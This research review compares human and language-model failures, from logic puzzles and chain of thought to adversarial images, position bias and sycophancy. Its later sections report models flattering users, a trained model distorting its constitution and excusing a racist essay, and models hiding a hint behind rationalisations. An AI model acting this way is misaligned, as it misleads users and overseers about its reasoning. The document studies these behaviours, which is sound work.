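Kappa records only whether each answer is right or wrong, so two systems count as agreeing even if one calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a lorry. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) looked at the wrong answers themselves. They used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

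LeGris and colleagues collected attempts from 1,729 people on 800 puzzles and compared their errors with those of two AI systems from 2024. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple prompt. The other used GPT-4o to write thousands of short programs per puzzle and chose among their outputs. Both were far weaker on these puzzles than current models.

Two wrong answers can be equally far from the correct one and still differ from each other. For wrong answers with the correct grid size, LeGris and colleagues measured how much of the grid would have to change to make it right. The average was 0.19 for people and 0.19 for each AI system. The average distance between a human error and an AI error on the same puzzle was 0.25, which they take as clear evidence that the errors were substantially different.

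That figure needs to be compared with the distance between two people's errors, which they don't give. People often give different wrong answers too, especially on hard puzzles. If two people's errors were also 0.25 apart on average, the AI's errors would differ from a person's no more than another person's do.

The kinds of error are better evidence. On the harder set of puzzles, about 9 per cent of people's errors copied a grid from the question, compared with 3.5 per cent for the GPT-4o system and 1.6 per cent for Claude. About a quarter of people's wrong answers were grids of the wrong size, compared with about a tenth or less for the AI systems. However, people built their answers by clicking, starting from a small black grid, and the screen had a button that copied the puzzle's input. Some of their errors may therefore have come from the controls rather than their reasoning. A fair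 comparison would need to rule this out, just as Lampinen had to equalise the instructions.

### Are AI mistakes distributed differently?

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that people's mistakes cluster at the edges of their knowledge and become more common when they are tired or distracted. Someone who makes one calculus mistake will probably make others, and will often admit to not knowing. Language models' mistakes, they say, come at seemingly random times and don't cluster around topics, so a model might be as likely to get calculus wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. They add that the models are as confident when wrong as when right.

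If this is true, it matters for the argument that people manage despite their mistakes. Schneier and Sanders point out that people manage partly through checks that suit human error. Casinos rotate their dealers, for example, and hospital staff mark the limb before surgery. Such checks could miss the errors of a system that is wrong as often as a person but in unexpected places.

The results from vision support the claim that AI systems and humans make errors on different inputs, but not the claim that AI errors are random. Two networks had a kappa of 0.711, whereas it would be near 0 if each failed at random. Their errors were highly systematic and looked odd only from a human point of view. Language models might behave differently from these image classifiers.

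The errors on the nested sentences are more direct evidence about language models. They clustered around a grammatical structure rather than a topic, so a user who sorted them by subject, as a teacher might sort a pupil's mistakes into calculus and geography, would see no pattern. Such errors may therefore be "seemingly random" without being random.

*H-ARC* gives mixed evidence. Nearly everyone solved one of the puzzles within two attempts, but neither AI system solved it, which fits Schneier and Sanders' picture. However, the GPT-4o system solved 166 (42 per cent) of the 391 harder-set puzzles that at least one person solved in two attempts, but only two of the nine that nobody did. This hints that puzzles that are hard for people were also harder for the system, but nine puzzles are too few to be sure.

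None of these experiments measured confidence, so they don't test that half of the claim. Schneier and Sanders also list several errors that language models share with people. Small changes in wording alter a model's answers, as they alter people's answers in opinion polls, and some models remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. Schneier and Sanders don't say how common such errors are compared with the strange ones, so their title may be more sweeping than their evidence.

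### Levels at which failures can match

The easiest match to observe is between answers, as when the pupil and the model both give the answer 42, but coincidence or copying could explain it. Failing on the same items shows that two systems have difficulty with the same things, even if their wrong answers differ.

A more informative test is to change the conditions and see whether both systems' failures change in the same way. If people lose track of nested clauses because they run out of working memory, writing things down should help them and a longer interruption should hurt. If a model's errors rose and fell with comparable changes, that would suggest it has a similar limit. Experimenters can also keep a problem's logic the same and change its subject, to see whether a believable conclusion misleads both people and models. Changes like these can separate failures that look identical on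 an ordinary test. For example, a pupil who makes mistakes in addition because he can't carry will improve after a lesson on carrying, while one who makes them because he is tired will improve after a rest.

Finally, the mechanism may match. Ying and colleagues use a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and its physical form. A brain and a computer differ in physical form, so the useful question is whether they use the same procedure. Behaviour alone can't fully settle this. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which always produce the same list by different steps. Researchers also have to look inside the system, but Millière and Rathkopf warn that a part they can identify in a network may contribute little to what the network does.

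However, a difference in mechanism isn't evidence that a failure is avoidable. If we can rule out copying, finding the same failure in two different procedures is better evidence that a limit makes it unavoidable than finding it twice in the same procedure.

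## Experiments that give people and models the same task

Psychologists had documented many human errors, and the conditions that cause them, long before language models existed. Researchers can therefore choose one of these errors, give a model the same kind of task, and see whether it makes the error under the same conditions.

### Believable conclusions

People are more likely to call an argument logical if they believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this a content effect. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, looked for it in nearly a thousand people and five language models. (The lead author is the same Andrew Lampinen who re-examined the nested-grammar results.)

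In one problem used by Lampinen and colleagues, the premises are that all diamonds are gems and that some gems are transparent, and the conclusion is that some diamonds are transparent. The instructions were to assume the premises and decide whether the conclusion follows. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the transparent gems might all be sapphires. Other problems had valid arguments, unbelievable conclusions, or made-up words in place of the nouns. The researchers wrote every problem from scratch so that the models could not have memorised the answers.

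People and all five models did better when belief and logic supported the same answer, mainly because they tended to accept any argument with a believable conclusion, valid or not. When the conclusion was unbelievable, the answers of people and most of the models depended more on the logic. When the arguments used made-up words, both people and models had a slight bias towards answering "valid".

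Within each type of problem, the models also tended to do better on the individual problems that people did better on. They were less confident on problems that took people longer. Confidence here means the difference between the probabilities a model gave to its top two answers.

People and models were mostly right on very easy problems, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, and the content had no detectable effect on their accuracy. Content mattered more in the psychologist Peter Wason's card puzzle. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over the D and the 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it. Most people choose the D, but they pick the 3 much more often than the 7. They do better with familiar rules, for example that children must finish their homework before playing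 games.

In Lampinen and colleagues' version, everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so a random pair would be right one time in six. People did not do significantly better than that overall, but they did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. The models also did better with realistic rules, although in two of the five the advantage fell just short of statistical significance. The models were usually more accurate than people. People often picked the two cards that the rule mentions, while the models more often picked a card to which the rule doesn't apply, like the F. The models' errors also depended on how the researchers scored their answers. People and models are therefore both sensitive to content here, but they may well choose their cards in different ways.

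Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may have copied the habit of leaning on belief from people's bad arguments in the training text. Or people and models may have developed it separately, because most of what they encounter is believable. Leaning on belief usually helps people reach true conclusions and helps models predict the next word. Because the problems were new, the models could not have copied particular answers, but they could still have copied the general habit.

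The effect varies widely among newer models. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 short arguments. They subtracted each model's accuracy on arguments where belief and logic conflict from its accuracy on those where they agree. The average gap was 10.8 percentage points. Twelve models had a positive gap, ranging from 0.8 to 46.9 points. Several of the best models had gaps under 2 points, but one "Thinking" model, which reasons at length before answering, had a gap of 28.

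These gaps need careful interpretation. Half of the arguments used made-up words, and Poddar and colleagues grouped the conclusions of those arguments with the unbelievable ones. A valid argument about "blargs" thus counts as a conflict between logic and belief, although nobody has beliefs about blargs. A model that tended to reject arguments containing unfamiliar words would look biased. A very accurate model also can't have a large gap. If it got 99 per cent of these arguments right, its gap could be at most about 2 points, even if every error fell on arguments where logic and belief conflict. The gap might reappear on harder arguments.

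Even so, the small gaps suggest that a language model need not be swayed by belief when it judges a short argument. The same may be true of people. *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, by Prystawski and Goodman, cites earlier research which found that people rely more on believability when they are in a hurry. Too little thinking time could therefore cause the failure in both people and models, and the best models may have had enough time to avoid it.

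*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition that penalizes models for content effects, describes a 2025 study that traced how a network works through such arguments. Some parts of the network performed the inference, while others carried beliefs about the subject and interfered with the inference. This locates the bias in the model, but the model could have acquired the interfering parts by copying people or by learning that believable sentences are common. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) lists content effects in several other forms of inference but describes the mechanisms as still poorly understood.

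### When thinking aloud makes things worse

If human failures are a guide to AI failures, they should predict failures that nobody has yet observed in a model. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* using chain of thought, which usually helps models, just as thinking in words usually helps people. They found six kinds of task in the psychological literature that people do worse at when they think in words, and adapted one experiment of each kind for models.

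In the first task, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules and had to say whether a new string followed them too. People can learn to do this without being able to state the rules, and trying to state them can make their judgements worse. In the second task, the model saw a face and had to find the same person among five others. The researchers generated all the faces from the same description of traits such as age, hair and eye colour, so putting a face into words helped little.

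The third task was to learn labels for ten vehicles over repeated passes through the list, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, and each vehicle had a unique licence plate. People who try to explain the labels tend to look for a general rule, so they are slow to learn the exceptions.

The other three tasks were to spot a contradiction between two statements, to judge how much water a glass would need to reach its rim at a certain tilt, and to choose the best of four flats from a long list of their features. The results for one model, GPT-4o, give a fair idea of the pattern:

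| Task | Answering directly | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden rules | 87.5% correct | 64.4% correct |
| Faces | 64.0% correct | 51.2% correct |
| Vehicles with exceptions | 2.9 rounds to learn | 12.5 rounds to learn |
| Contradictions (one of three sets) | 53.2% correct | 93.9% correct |
| Tilted glasses | 38% correct | 40% correct |
| Flats (closest options) | 47% correct | 45% correct |

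So the models shared the human failure on three of the six tasks. Not every model fit the overall result for a task. Chain of thought made no significant difference to Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the hidden rules, and it made Gemini 1.5 Pro somewhat worse at spotting contradictions. The largest drop that Liu and colleagues report, 36.3 points on the hidden rules, is between GPT-4o answering directly and o1-preview, a different model that always reasons first, so some of the drop may come from other differences between the two.

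Liu and colleagues explain the split by which human limits the models share. Language is poorly suited to describing a face or a complicated pattern of letters, for models and people alike. Verbal reasoning also favours simple rules over lists of exceptions. With chain of thought, GPT-4o never classified much more than eight in ten vehicles correctly, the score it would get by following the tempting rule.

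In the other tasks, the models lacked whatever limit or ability explains the human result. The people who became worse at spotting contradictions had no training in logic, while the models had been trained on a great deal of text about it. People judge the glasses better by imagining the movement than by talking about it, but the models have no experience of moving anything. The people choosing a flat saw 48 statements for four seconds each, which was too much to remember. The models were given more than six times as many, but all of the statements remained available to them, and most of the models chose better after reasoning.

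This account seems sensible, and Liu and colleagues give the reasons for expecting it before reporting the results. But they did not test new human participants, and they changed the tasks to suit the models. They concede that these changes might explain why some human failures did not appear. For example, an AI agent with a limited memory might have chosen flats as badly as people did. That result would support the idea that a memory limit causes the human failure, but it would also make three out of six a poor estimate of how often human failures carry over to models.

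To check whether human failures predicted AI failures better than chance, Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without chain of thought. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from the earlier set, and none had a larger average drop in performance with chain of thought than theirs. But the 50 results came from several models on the same six tasks, so for testing whether human failures predict AI ones, the sample size is closer to six than to 50.

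The models probably didn't copy these failures directly, since hardly any text shows people misjudging strings of letters because they talked about them first. But the models did learn from human text how to explain things, including the habit of looking for a simple rule, and that habit may cause the failure. When the prompt told the models to match licence plates, they did as well with chain of thought as when answering directly, so the vehicle failure was one of performance rather than competence. On the hidden-rule task, a similar hint to look at pairs of adjacent letters raised GPT-4o's accuracy only to about 68 per cent.

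Reasoning still sometimes hurts newer models. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker intends, but could lead a model to abandon a correct first answer on questions with tricky wording or simple physics. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning was associated with failure on questions about what other people believe, and that capping its length helped. People may not share these failures. Liu and colleagues mention evidence that people who think for longer do better on questions with a tempting wrong answer. If the trick questions in *BrainBench* are of that type, thinking would help people on the same questions where it hurts models.

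### Images altered to fool a classifier

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it, for instance by calling a school bus an ostrich. The alteration is often so faint that a person would dismiss it as a flaw in the image. People don't seem to share this failure.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether image alterations that fool classifiers also affect people. They used alterations that fooled many different classifiers, adjusted their method to match the early stages of human vision, and gave people little time to look. The alterations influenced people's answers. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also found that such alterations influence people.

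The same alteration to an image can affect people's answers much less than a classifier's. Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that an alteration raises the share of people who call an elephant a clock from 1 to 3 per cent, and the share of classifiers that do so from 1 to 95 per cent. A large enough experiment would detect the effect in both, but only the classifiers fail in any practical sense.

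Showing people an image only briefly makes the comparison fairer, because a classifier usually processes an image once, while people can normally look again. But the result then doesn't show that people would make the same mistakes if they could look for longer.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone tested whether people could anticipate the label a machine would give an adversarial image. People did so reliably for photographs, handwritten digits, 3D objects and even patterns resembling television static. This suggests that people can pick out some of the features the machine relies on. But someone who guesses that a machine will label a patch of static as a bird doesn't see a bird there herself.

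Even this agreement may be weaker than it looks. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks varied greatly between images and between participants. People seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, and the short list of labels helped them. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images, labels and attack methods, agreement fell almost to chance.

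Some apparent AI failures may not be failures. Bartoldson and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), studied classifiers trained to resist attack on a standard set of small pictures. The best published classifier was right on 71 per cent of the attacked pictures. They predicted that accuracy would level off near 90 per cent however much computing power developers used, based on how it had grown with computing power and data.

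Bartoldson and colleagues then ran a small study with people, which suggested that the original label no longer fitted about 10 per cent of the attacked pictures. If an attack makes a blurry picture of a cat look like a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is arguably right. The ceiling near 90 per cent would then result from the test rather than from a limit on vision. Of the 29 errors in every 100 pictures, very roughly 10 might be due to labels that no longer fit. The other 19 or so would be errors that people mostly avoid. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that removing them with current methods would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 advanced chips.

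### Outdated information

People sometimes recall an old phone number when they want the new one. Psychologists call this proactive interference, meaning that earlier information disrupts the recall of later information. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested language models for this interference by giving them long lists of updates to the values of different categories. For example, "visual art" might first have the value "Braque", then "Pollock", then "Basquiat", with updates to other categories mixed in. At the end, the model had to give the latest value for each category.

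The main experiment used 46 categories and between 3 and 400 updates for each. Accuracy fell by about the same number of percentage points each time the number of updates doubled. The models' wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the right category, but under heavy interference they increasingly gave values that had never been on the list. Larger models stayed accurate through more updates, but the ability to accept longer texts didn't help.

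Length alone doesn't explain the decline. In another experiment, Wang and Sun kept the list the same length and changed only how many categories the model had to report. One model was almost perfect with two categories but got under 5 per cent correct with all 46.

Wang and Sun argue that people suffer much less from this kind of interference. Human accuracy falls at first and then levels off, apparently because people discard old associations as they learn new ones. People can also partly forget on request. When Wang and Sun told the models to forget the earlier updates, accuracy barely improved, and many of the wrong answers were now values from just before the instruction. Chain of thought did not help in three of the four pairs of models they compared.

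A fake exchange in the middle of the list did help. In it, a user asked for the current values and an assistant answered, and the remaining updates then followed as a new task. With this change, one model did as well after 150 updates as it had previously done after 30 to 45. So the models could ignore some of the old information when the text marked a boundary this way, even though a plain request didn't work.

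The comparison with people is less direct than it sounds. The levelling-off in people comes from a 2009 experiment by Oberauer and Vockenberg, and Wang and Sun's longest lists had 18,400 entries, far more than anyone could take in during a memory experiment. The models also had the whole list available when they answered. A fair comparison might be with a person who has a printed list and can look up the last entry for each category. That person would probably do very well, but by searching rather than remembering. The evidence that the models do badly is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much worse they do than people.

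Wang and Sun draw a parallel with human working memory, and the parallel has some support. People find longer words harder to remember, and the models' accuracy also fell steeply when the values were longer. But the models' accuracy did not level off as people's does, and instructions to forget hardly helped the models, though they help people. If people and models shared a mechanism, they should respond alike in both cases. Wang and Sun attribute the weakness to the transformer design, which would make it design-bound, but they would need to test other designs to show this. Their experiments also ended in May 2025, so they do not cover later models.

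Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) gave people and language models the same new set of word analogies and found that interference from words with similar meanings made both perform worse. The interference also led people to reason one step at a time. The researchers leave open whether step-by-step thinking helps people and models for similar reasons.

### What happens without human text

Copying human writing explains some of these failures much better than others. Human writing contains many bad arguments for believable conclusions but few examples of people misreading a list of 400 updates. Even without copying, the human and AI failures could have unrelated causes.

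Prystawski and Goodman removed human text from the comparison. They taught people how five lights in a row were connected. Each light was either always in the same state as its neighbour or always in the opposite state. People then had to work out the state of one light from that of another, up to four steps away. Half of the people had five seconds for each answer, and the rest had no time limit.

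Prystawski and Goodman expected that people in a hurry would stop reasoning and guess whenever the lights weren't neighbours. In fact, hurried people did worse at every distance, including with neighbouring lights. It looked as if they were still going step by step but making more errors at each step. If the chance of an error at each step is *p*, and two errors cancel out, the chance of a correct answer after *n* steps is:

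(1 + (1 − 2*p*)ⁿ) ÷ 2

With a 10 per cent chance of error per step, someone would be right 90 per cent of the time after one step and about 70 per cent after four. With a 30 per cent chance, they would be right 70 per cent of the time after one step and 51 per cent after four, which is hardly better than guessing.

They then trained small transformers from scratch using only the states of neighbouring lights. To imitate time pressure, they took each prediction from an earlier layer, before the network had finished its computation. They report that this can account for the human pattern. The networks were trained on no human text, so they can't have copied the errors from people's writing.

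This is good evidence that too little computation per step is enough to produce such errors. It is weaker evidence that the same shortage causes them in people, because Prystawski and Goodman built the shortage into the networks and also led them through the lights in the right order. It also doesn't explain why a commercial language model accepts a bad argument about diamonds, since that model was trained on both many human arguments and many believable sentences.

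More matched tests of the same kind would be of limited help in finding out whether models copied the content effect from people or arrived at it independently for similar reasons. Under either explanation, models should find the same problems hard as people do, so a closer match would barely favor one over the other. Lampinen and colleagues suggest changing the training data and what the training rewards to find out which of these produces the bias.

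## Changing the training or the design to find the cause

Researchers who can retrain a model can change one suspected cause of a bias, keep everything else the same, and see whether the bias changes.

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, name three factors that may contribute to human-like cognitive biases (systematic departures from rational judgement) in language models. The biases may come from errors in the pretraining text or from the architecture, particularly causal masking, which lets the model use only the current word and those before it when processing each word. Training on the preferences of biased human raters may strengthen the biases.

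Song and colleagues call these biases "fundamental" in the design-bound sense. They define fundamental failures as ones that are usually intrinsic to the architectures of language models and that appear across many tasks. Developers could choose different text, a different mask or different raters, and the survey lists remedies of this kind. Song and colleagues also warn that the biases are difficult to eliminate completely, which is a weaker claim than saying that every possible system must have them.

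The three possible causes imply different remedies and predictions. If the bias comes from the training text, filtering the text should reduce it, but hiring better raters should not. If it comes from the attention mask, it should appear even in a network that was never trained on human writing. If it comes from the raters, it should be weak before preference training and should shrink when the ratings change.

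A bias can also have more than one cause. If it needs both biased text and biased raters, removing either will remove it, and neither is the only cause. If either is enough by itself, removing just one will change nothing, although both are causes. So when a bias survives a change in the raters, the original raters may still have been one of its causes.

### Human text

The most direct way to test whether the pretraining text causes a bias would be to pretrain the same network on two different collections of writing, but that is very expensive. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, changed the later training instead. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had used different sets of instruction data (example requests paired with good answers), and trained each model separately on each set, which gave four combinations.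 If biases come from the instruction data, models trained on the same set should end up with similar biases, but if they come from pretraining, each model should keep its own biases whichever set it gets.

Chance also affects training, for instance through the order of the examples, so Itzhak and colleagues trained each combination three times with different random settings. They measured 32 biases by comparing a model's answers to two versions of a question. One of these biases was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences the answer. The plain version asked what level of allocation the model would choose for some purpose, and the other version first asked whether it meant to allocate more than 74 per cent. Scores ranged from −1 to 1, where positive meant the expected human bias and negative meant its opposite.

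Some scores changed a lot between runs that differed only by chance. Even so, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data. A standard measure of how well items fall into groups, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.104 for groups based on pretraining, 0.028 for groups based on instruction data, and 0.014 for random groups. Pretraining clearly mattered more, but the grouping was still loose. Models with different pretraining were on average only about 12 per cent further apart than models with the same pretraining.

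The results for belief bias, another name for the content effect on logical arguments, are harder to explain. Both models scored close to zero before instruction training. Afterwards, on valid arguments, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo scored −0.32, a bias in the opposite direction to the human one. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most versions of each model kept the direction of that model's bias. They infer that pretraining creates a hidden bias and instruction training brings it out. The pretrained models may instead have been too poor at following the questions to show a bias. In either case, learning from human text did not guarantee a human-like bias.

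This experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the text. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as training text, so "pretraining" here covers everything before the instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues found the same grouping in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which are much closer to each other in size and design, and this makes the text a more likely source. But they didn't pretrain any models from scratch. The survey cites their work for the claim that models inherit biases from errors in human language, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports.

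### Causal masking

People tend to remember the beginning and end of a list best, and some language models show a similar bias with long documents. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of the models' bias comes from the network's design.

In a transformer, each layer mixes information from different words. Suppose a text has three words and each word draws equally on every word it can see. The first word sees only itself, the second sees two words and the third sees all three. From the second layer on, the third word draws on words that have already absorbed something from the first. The first word's share of the mixture therefore grows:

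| Layers | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

Wu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the first word's share approaches 100 per cent as the number of layers grows, whatever the words mean. The theorem covers a network made only of attention layers, which do this mixing, and the other parts of a real language model could weaken the effect.

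They then trained small networks on a matching task. Each network saw eight items, each followed by a label, and had to label a ninth item that matched one of them. The items were random lists of numbers, so the networks had no human writing to copy, and the matching item was equally likely to be in any position. The trained networks still did better when the matching item came early, and adding layers made the difference larger. This is strong evidence that the bias comes from the networks' design rather than the training data.

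But people favour both ends, whereas on balanced data the networks mainly favoured the beginning. With the causal mask alone, that was the only preference they learned. They became good at both ends and worse in the middle only when the training data put the right answer in the first or last position and they had a position encoding, an extra signal that marks where each item stands. With this signal, they could learn to favour both ends even without the mask.

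Wu and colleagues wonder whether human attention has shaped language so that people put important information at the beginning and end. If so, a model could learn the human pattern from text, and part of the resemblance would be inherited. They leave the question open because nobody knows how important information is distributed in natural language.

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) also traces the bias to causal attention and position encodings, because the other components treat a document the same way wherever it appears. To make the order of documents irrelevant, a designer has to make the attention calculation give the same result in every order. This makes sense for comparing job applications, but not for the words within a sentence, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" mean different things. A model needs some sensitivity to order to understand language, but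 it doesn't need to prefer the first application it is given.

### Human preferences and flattery

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, even when it is wrong. The usual explanation is that raters prefer answers that agree with the user, so preference training makes agreement more likely. In preference training, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which answers raters will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that get a high reward.

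Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this increases sycophancy. In an idealised version of the training, each possible answer becomes more or less probable according to a weight:

weight = e^(β × reward)

Here β is larger the harder the training pushes towards high rewards. When a user has stated something false, the model's odds of agreeing change as follows:

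new odds = old odds × (average weight of agreeing answers ÷ average weight of correcting answers)

Suppose a model agrees with false statements 20 per cent of the time, so its odds of agreeing are 0.25. If agreeing answers have, on average, twice the weight of correcting answers, the odds rise to 0.5 and the model agrees a third of the time. A model that started at 1 per cent would rise only to about 2 per cent. Preference training thus amplifies a habit the model already has if agreeing answers have the higher weight, and reduces it if correcting answers do.

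Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, answers that agreed with the user got a higher average reward than answers that corrected the user. They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement got the higher average reward and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts. Because sycophancy fell on most of the questions, the theory doesn't imply that preference training must make a model more sycophantic overall.

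It often doesn't, according to Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They tested three small models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. One test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. Another measured how often it sided with the user's stated opinion, and a third how often it flattered or indulged users who asked for advice. These are the results for one of the models, OLMo 3, where higher figures mean more sycophancy:

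| Test | Pretrained | After instruction data | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Siding with the user's opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Flattering or indulging the user | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

Preference training raised all three sycophancy scores for OLMo 3, but only slightly. Across the three models and three tests, it raised sycophancy in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the final level was present before preference training began. The largest late increase, 11.7 points on the opinion test, came from a stage that rewards answers software can check, so raters who liked being flattered are unlikely to have caused it.

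The raters may still be partly responsible. Much of the instruction data came from larger language models that had gone through preference training, so human preferences may have reached the small models indirectly. Yang and colleagues also found that the answers marked as preferred looked more sycophantic than the rejected ones, by a measure of the models' internal activity. The push toward sycophancy that Shapira and colleagues describe does seem to exist, but it comes late in training and adds little in these models.

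*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined the ratings themselves. It counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification, so agreeing that Paris is in France did not count. In Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes by real users, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival 28.4 per cent of the time and less agreeable 19.8 per cent of the time, and the rest were ties. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

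The advantage of the more agreeable answer also varied with the raters. On false or unjustified moral claims, that answer had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but a disadvantage of 2.3 points in a five-country collection of ratings designed to capture diverse values. It is evidently possible to collect human ratings that do not reward flattery.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of a reward directly by training a small model many times with an AI judge in place of human raters, changing only the judge's instructions. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, they wrote one set of instructions to promote the value and another to promote its opposite. To promote supportiveness, for example, they told the judge to reward answers that validated the user's views. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 per cent when the judge promoted the values and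 36.9 per cent when it promoted their opposites, and it was higher with the value than with its opposite in all 20 cases. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. When they picked values at random, promoting the value raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant reward can produce sycophancy, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

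The strongest evidence that sycophancy is avoidable comes from comparing finished models. Across 14 models given the same 3,298 test messages, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 per cent (about six messages) to 47.88 per cent. The measure doesn't penalise needless disagreement, so a model could get a low score by contradicting everybody. Unless the lowest-scoring models did that, a system can answer such messages without sycophancy.

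### Reward and rationalisation

People often stress the reasons for a conclusion they already want and play down the reasons against it. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, produced something similar in a language model through reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that score well.

Their model, Llama 3 8B, had to choose between a safe option and a risky one, or between a small payoff now and a larger one later. They rewarded one choice in some runs and the opposite choice in others. They then gave the trained model a "constitution", a list of written principles that called for the choice they had not rewarded. As training went on, the model followed the constitution less and less, and its chain of thought increasingly distorted the principles to fit the rewarded choice. In a separate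 run that rewarded compliance with harmful requests, the model justified writing a racist essay by claiming that the essay would anger people, which would raise awareness and help combat racism.

Another language model rated how motivated each piece of reasoning was, from 1 to 5. One of the researchers independently rated 50 examples, and 46 of those ratings were within a point of the model's.

The reward determined which choice the model came to defend. One could take this as evidence that reward itself causes motivated reasoning. People respond to rewards too, and a salesman on commission has an incentive to believe in the product. If reward is the cause, the failure might be convergent, meaning we should expect it in any system that learns from rewards and has to give reasons.

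However, Llama had been trained on an enormous amount of human argument before Howe and Carroll rewarded anything. It could already write excuses, and the reward may only have led it to use that ability. The experiment changed the reward but not the text, so it can't show whether the reward would produce excuses in a model that hadn't learned them from people. Testing that would require a design like the one Itzhak and colleagues used, with four combinations: models trained with or without human rationalisations, each with and without a reward for a fixed conclusion. If the models without the human examples still produced excuses, copying could not be the explanation. Removing every rationalisation from the training text would be very hard, though.

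The prompt may also have contributed. In the main experiments, Howe and Carroll told the model to state what it thought was the right answer before going through the principles one by one. Anyone who has to give an answer first and then discuss rules that conflict with it is likely to sound as if they are rationalizing. When Howe and Carroll simply told the model to follow the constitution, motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly, so the order of the prompt is probably not the whole explanation.

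Another apparently self-interested bias looks more likely to come from learned association than from reward. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models favour themselves, and that this preference follows whichever identity they have in the conversation, even a mistaken one. Rewarding a model for protecting its own interests would be unlikely to teach it to favour somebody else's name. An association between "I" and good things, which is common in human writing, would produce this pattern.

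### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also change a finished model's internal activity while it answers. Yang and colleagues gave their three models pairs of answers that differed only in whether the answer agreed with the user, and averaged the difference in internal activity. This gave them a "direction" for sycophancy that they could add to the activity or subtract from it. They then asked the models 20 advice questions that contained plausible but misguided beliefs.

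Adding the direction raised the sycophancy score by 20 to 27 points out of 100 in two of the models and barely changed it in OLMo 3. Subtracting it lowered the scores, which started between 21 and 28, by 5 to 11 points, but only OLMo 3's drop was clearly larger than expected by chance. The direction influences sycophancy, but more than half of the behaviour remains after subtracting it.

Position bias may be easier to locate. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) finds channels of internal activity whose values rise or fall steadily with a word's position. These channels help to produce the bias, and the paper proposes rescaling just one of them. If a repair this small works, the bias depends on a detail of the network rather than on the task.

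*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) studied motivated reasoning in models given a hint favouring one answer. Such models often switch to the hinted answer and then justify it without mentioning the hint. The researchers trained a probe, a simple program that makes predictions from a network's internal activity. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probe predicted motivated reasoning as well as another language model could after reading the entire chain of thought. The model was therefore already inclined towards the hinted answer before it gave reasons. People, too, sometimes decide first and find reasons later. But a probe only shows that the information is present, and the researchers would have to alter the activity it reads to show that this activity causes the rationalising.

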